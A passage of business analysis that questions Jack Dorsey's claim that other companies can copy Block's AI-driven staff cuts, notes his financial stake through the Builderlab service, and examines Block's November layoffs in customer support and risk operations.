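In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same. Adams presented this as a pitch to financial services companies in particular.

Banks and payment companies share some of Block's work, including writing software and checking for fraud. But on the same day's call, Dorsey said Block could build Buzz so quickly only because of work that had "compounded over the past 2 years", and that this work had let it do things other companies hadn't been able to. Block also works remotely, so its AI tools can read a written record of most decisions. A bank that makes decisions in meetings would have to start writing them down.

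If other companies also need two years of preparation, most of them couldn't have followed Block by February 2027. Dorsey's forecast is more plausible if they can buy what Block had to build. In November, Block began offering Builderlab, a service based on Buzz for companies that want people and AI agents to work together. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that Dorsey said at the launch event that Block had built the tools for its own use and now saw a business opportunity much larger than Block.

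Dorsey therefore has a financial interest in persuading other companies to reorganize as Block did. That is a reason to treat his current claims about that structure more cautiously than his original forecast, which he made before Buzz or Builderlab was on the market.

Imitators would also lack Block's lending boom. A company whose sales grow 3% a year could dismiss 40% of its staff and report a large jump in profit, but if the cut drove away a few per cent of its customers, its sales would shrink. Block could have lost the same share and still reported growth of well over 10%.

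### The November layoffs

On 4 November, Block told some Cash App and Square employees that it was eliminating their jobs. It had published its third-quarter results the day before, and its shares were rising 15%. Baller Alert, drawing on an internal message seen by Business Insider, reports that the cuts affected Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations. Some people would leave with severance, and others would enter consultation. Block didn't disclose how many jobs were involved and declined to comment.

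The message described fewer roles, some changed responsibilities and some new reporting lines. It mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so that people could concentrate on more complex work, but did not mention AI, which Dorsey had made central to his February announcement. It is hard to tell from the message alone whether Block was attributing this round of layoffs to AI, since "better tools" could mean automation or just better software.

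American staff would get at least seven weeks' severance, plus a week for each year of service. Those who signed an agreement could also stay on the payroll for 90 days without working. The two together come to a minimum of about 20 weeks' pay, the same as in February. Health cover would last three months, half as long as in February.

Dorsey had justified the size of the February cut by arguing that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale, focus and trust. Eight months later, Block was starting at least its fourth round since the beginning of 2024. Block says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, which would make the November layoffs a separate decision. That may well be correct for accounting purposes, but the harm Dorsey warned about comes from employees wondering whether they will be next, and assigning the charges to a different plan is unlikely to reduce that worry.

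How far this counts against Dorsey depends on how many people Block dismissed, which is not known. Dismissing 60 people, about 1% of its staff, would be what most large companies do in an ordinary year, but dismissing 600 would repeat the kind of 10% cut that he had called soul-crushing.

The November cuts hit customer support and risk, two areas for which Block gave investors no productivity figure in February, although it gave one for engineers. If AI tools have since become good enough to handle routine cases in those areas, the cuts support Dorsey's view that companies need fewer people. They could also be an ordinary effort to save money before the new year, or a correction to a February plan that kept more support staff than Block turned out to need. Losses on loans and transactions were rising fast, so cutting Risk Operations could be expensive if the people leaving were helping to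 contain those losses, though what they did isn't clear from the message.

Dorsey wanted to make a single cut, but he also expected the tools to keep improving every week. If they do, Block will need fewer and fewer people, and it will have to dismiss more staff, leave vacancies unfilled or find new work for those it keeps. Any company that accepts his reasoning will face the same choice after its first big cut.
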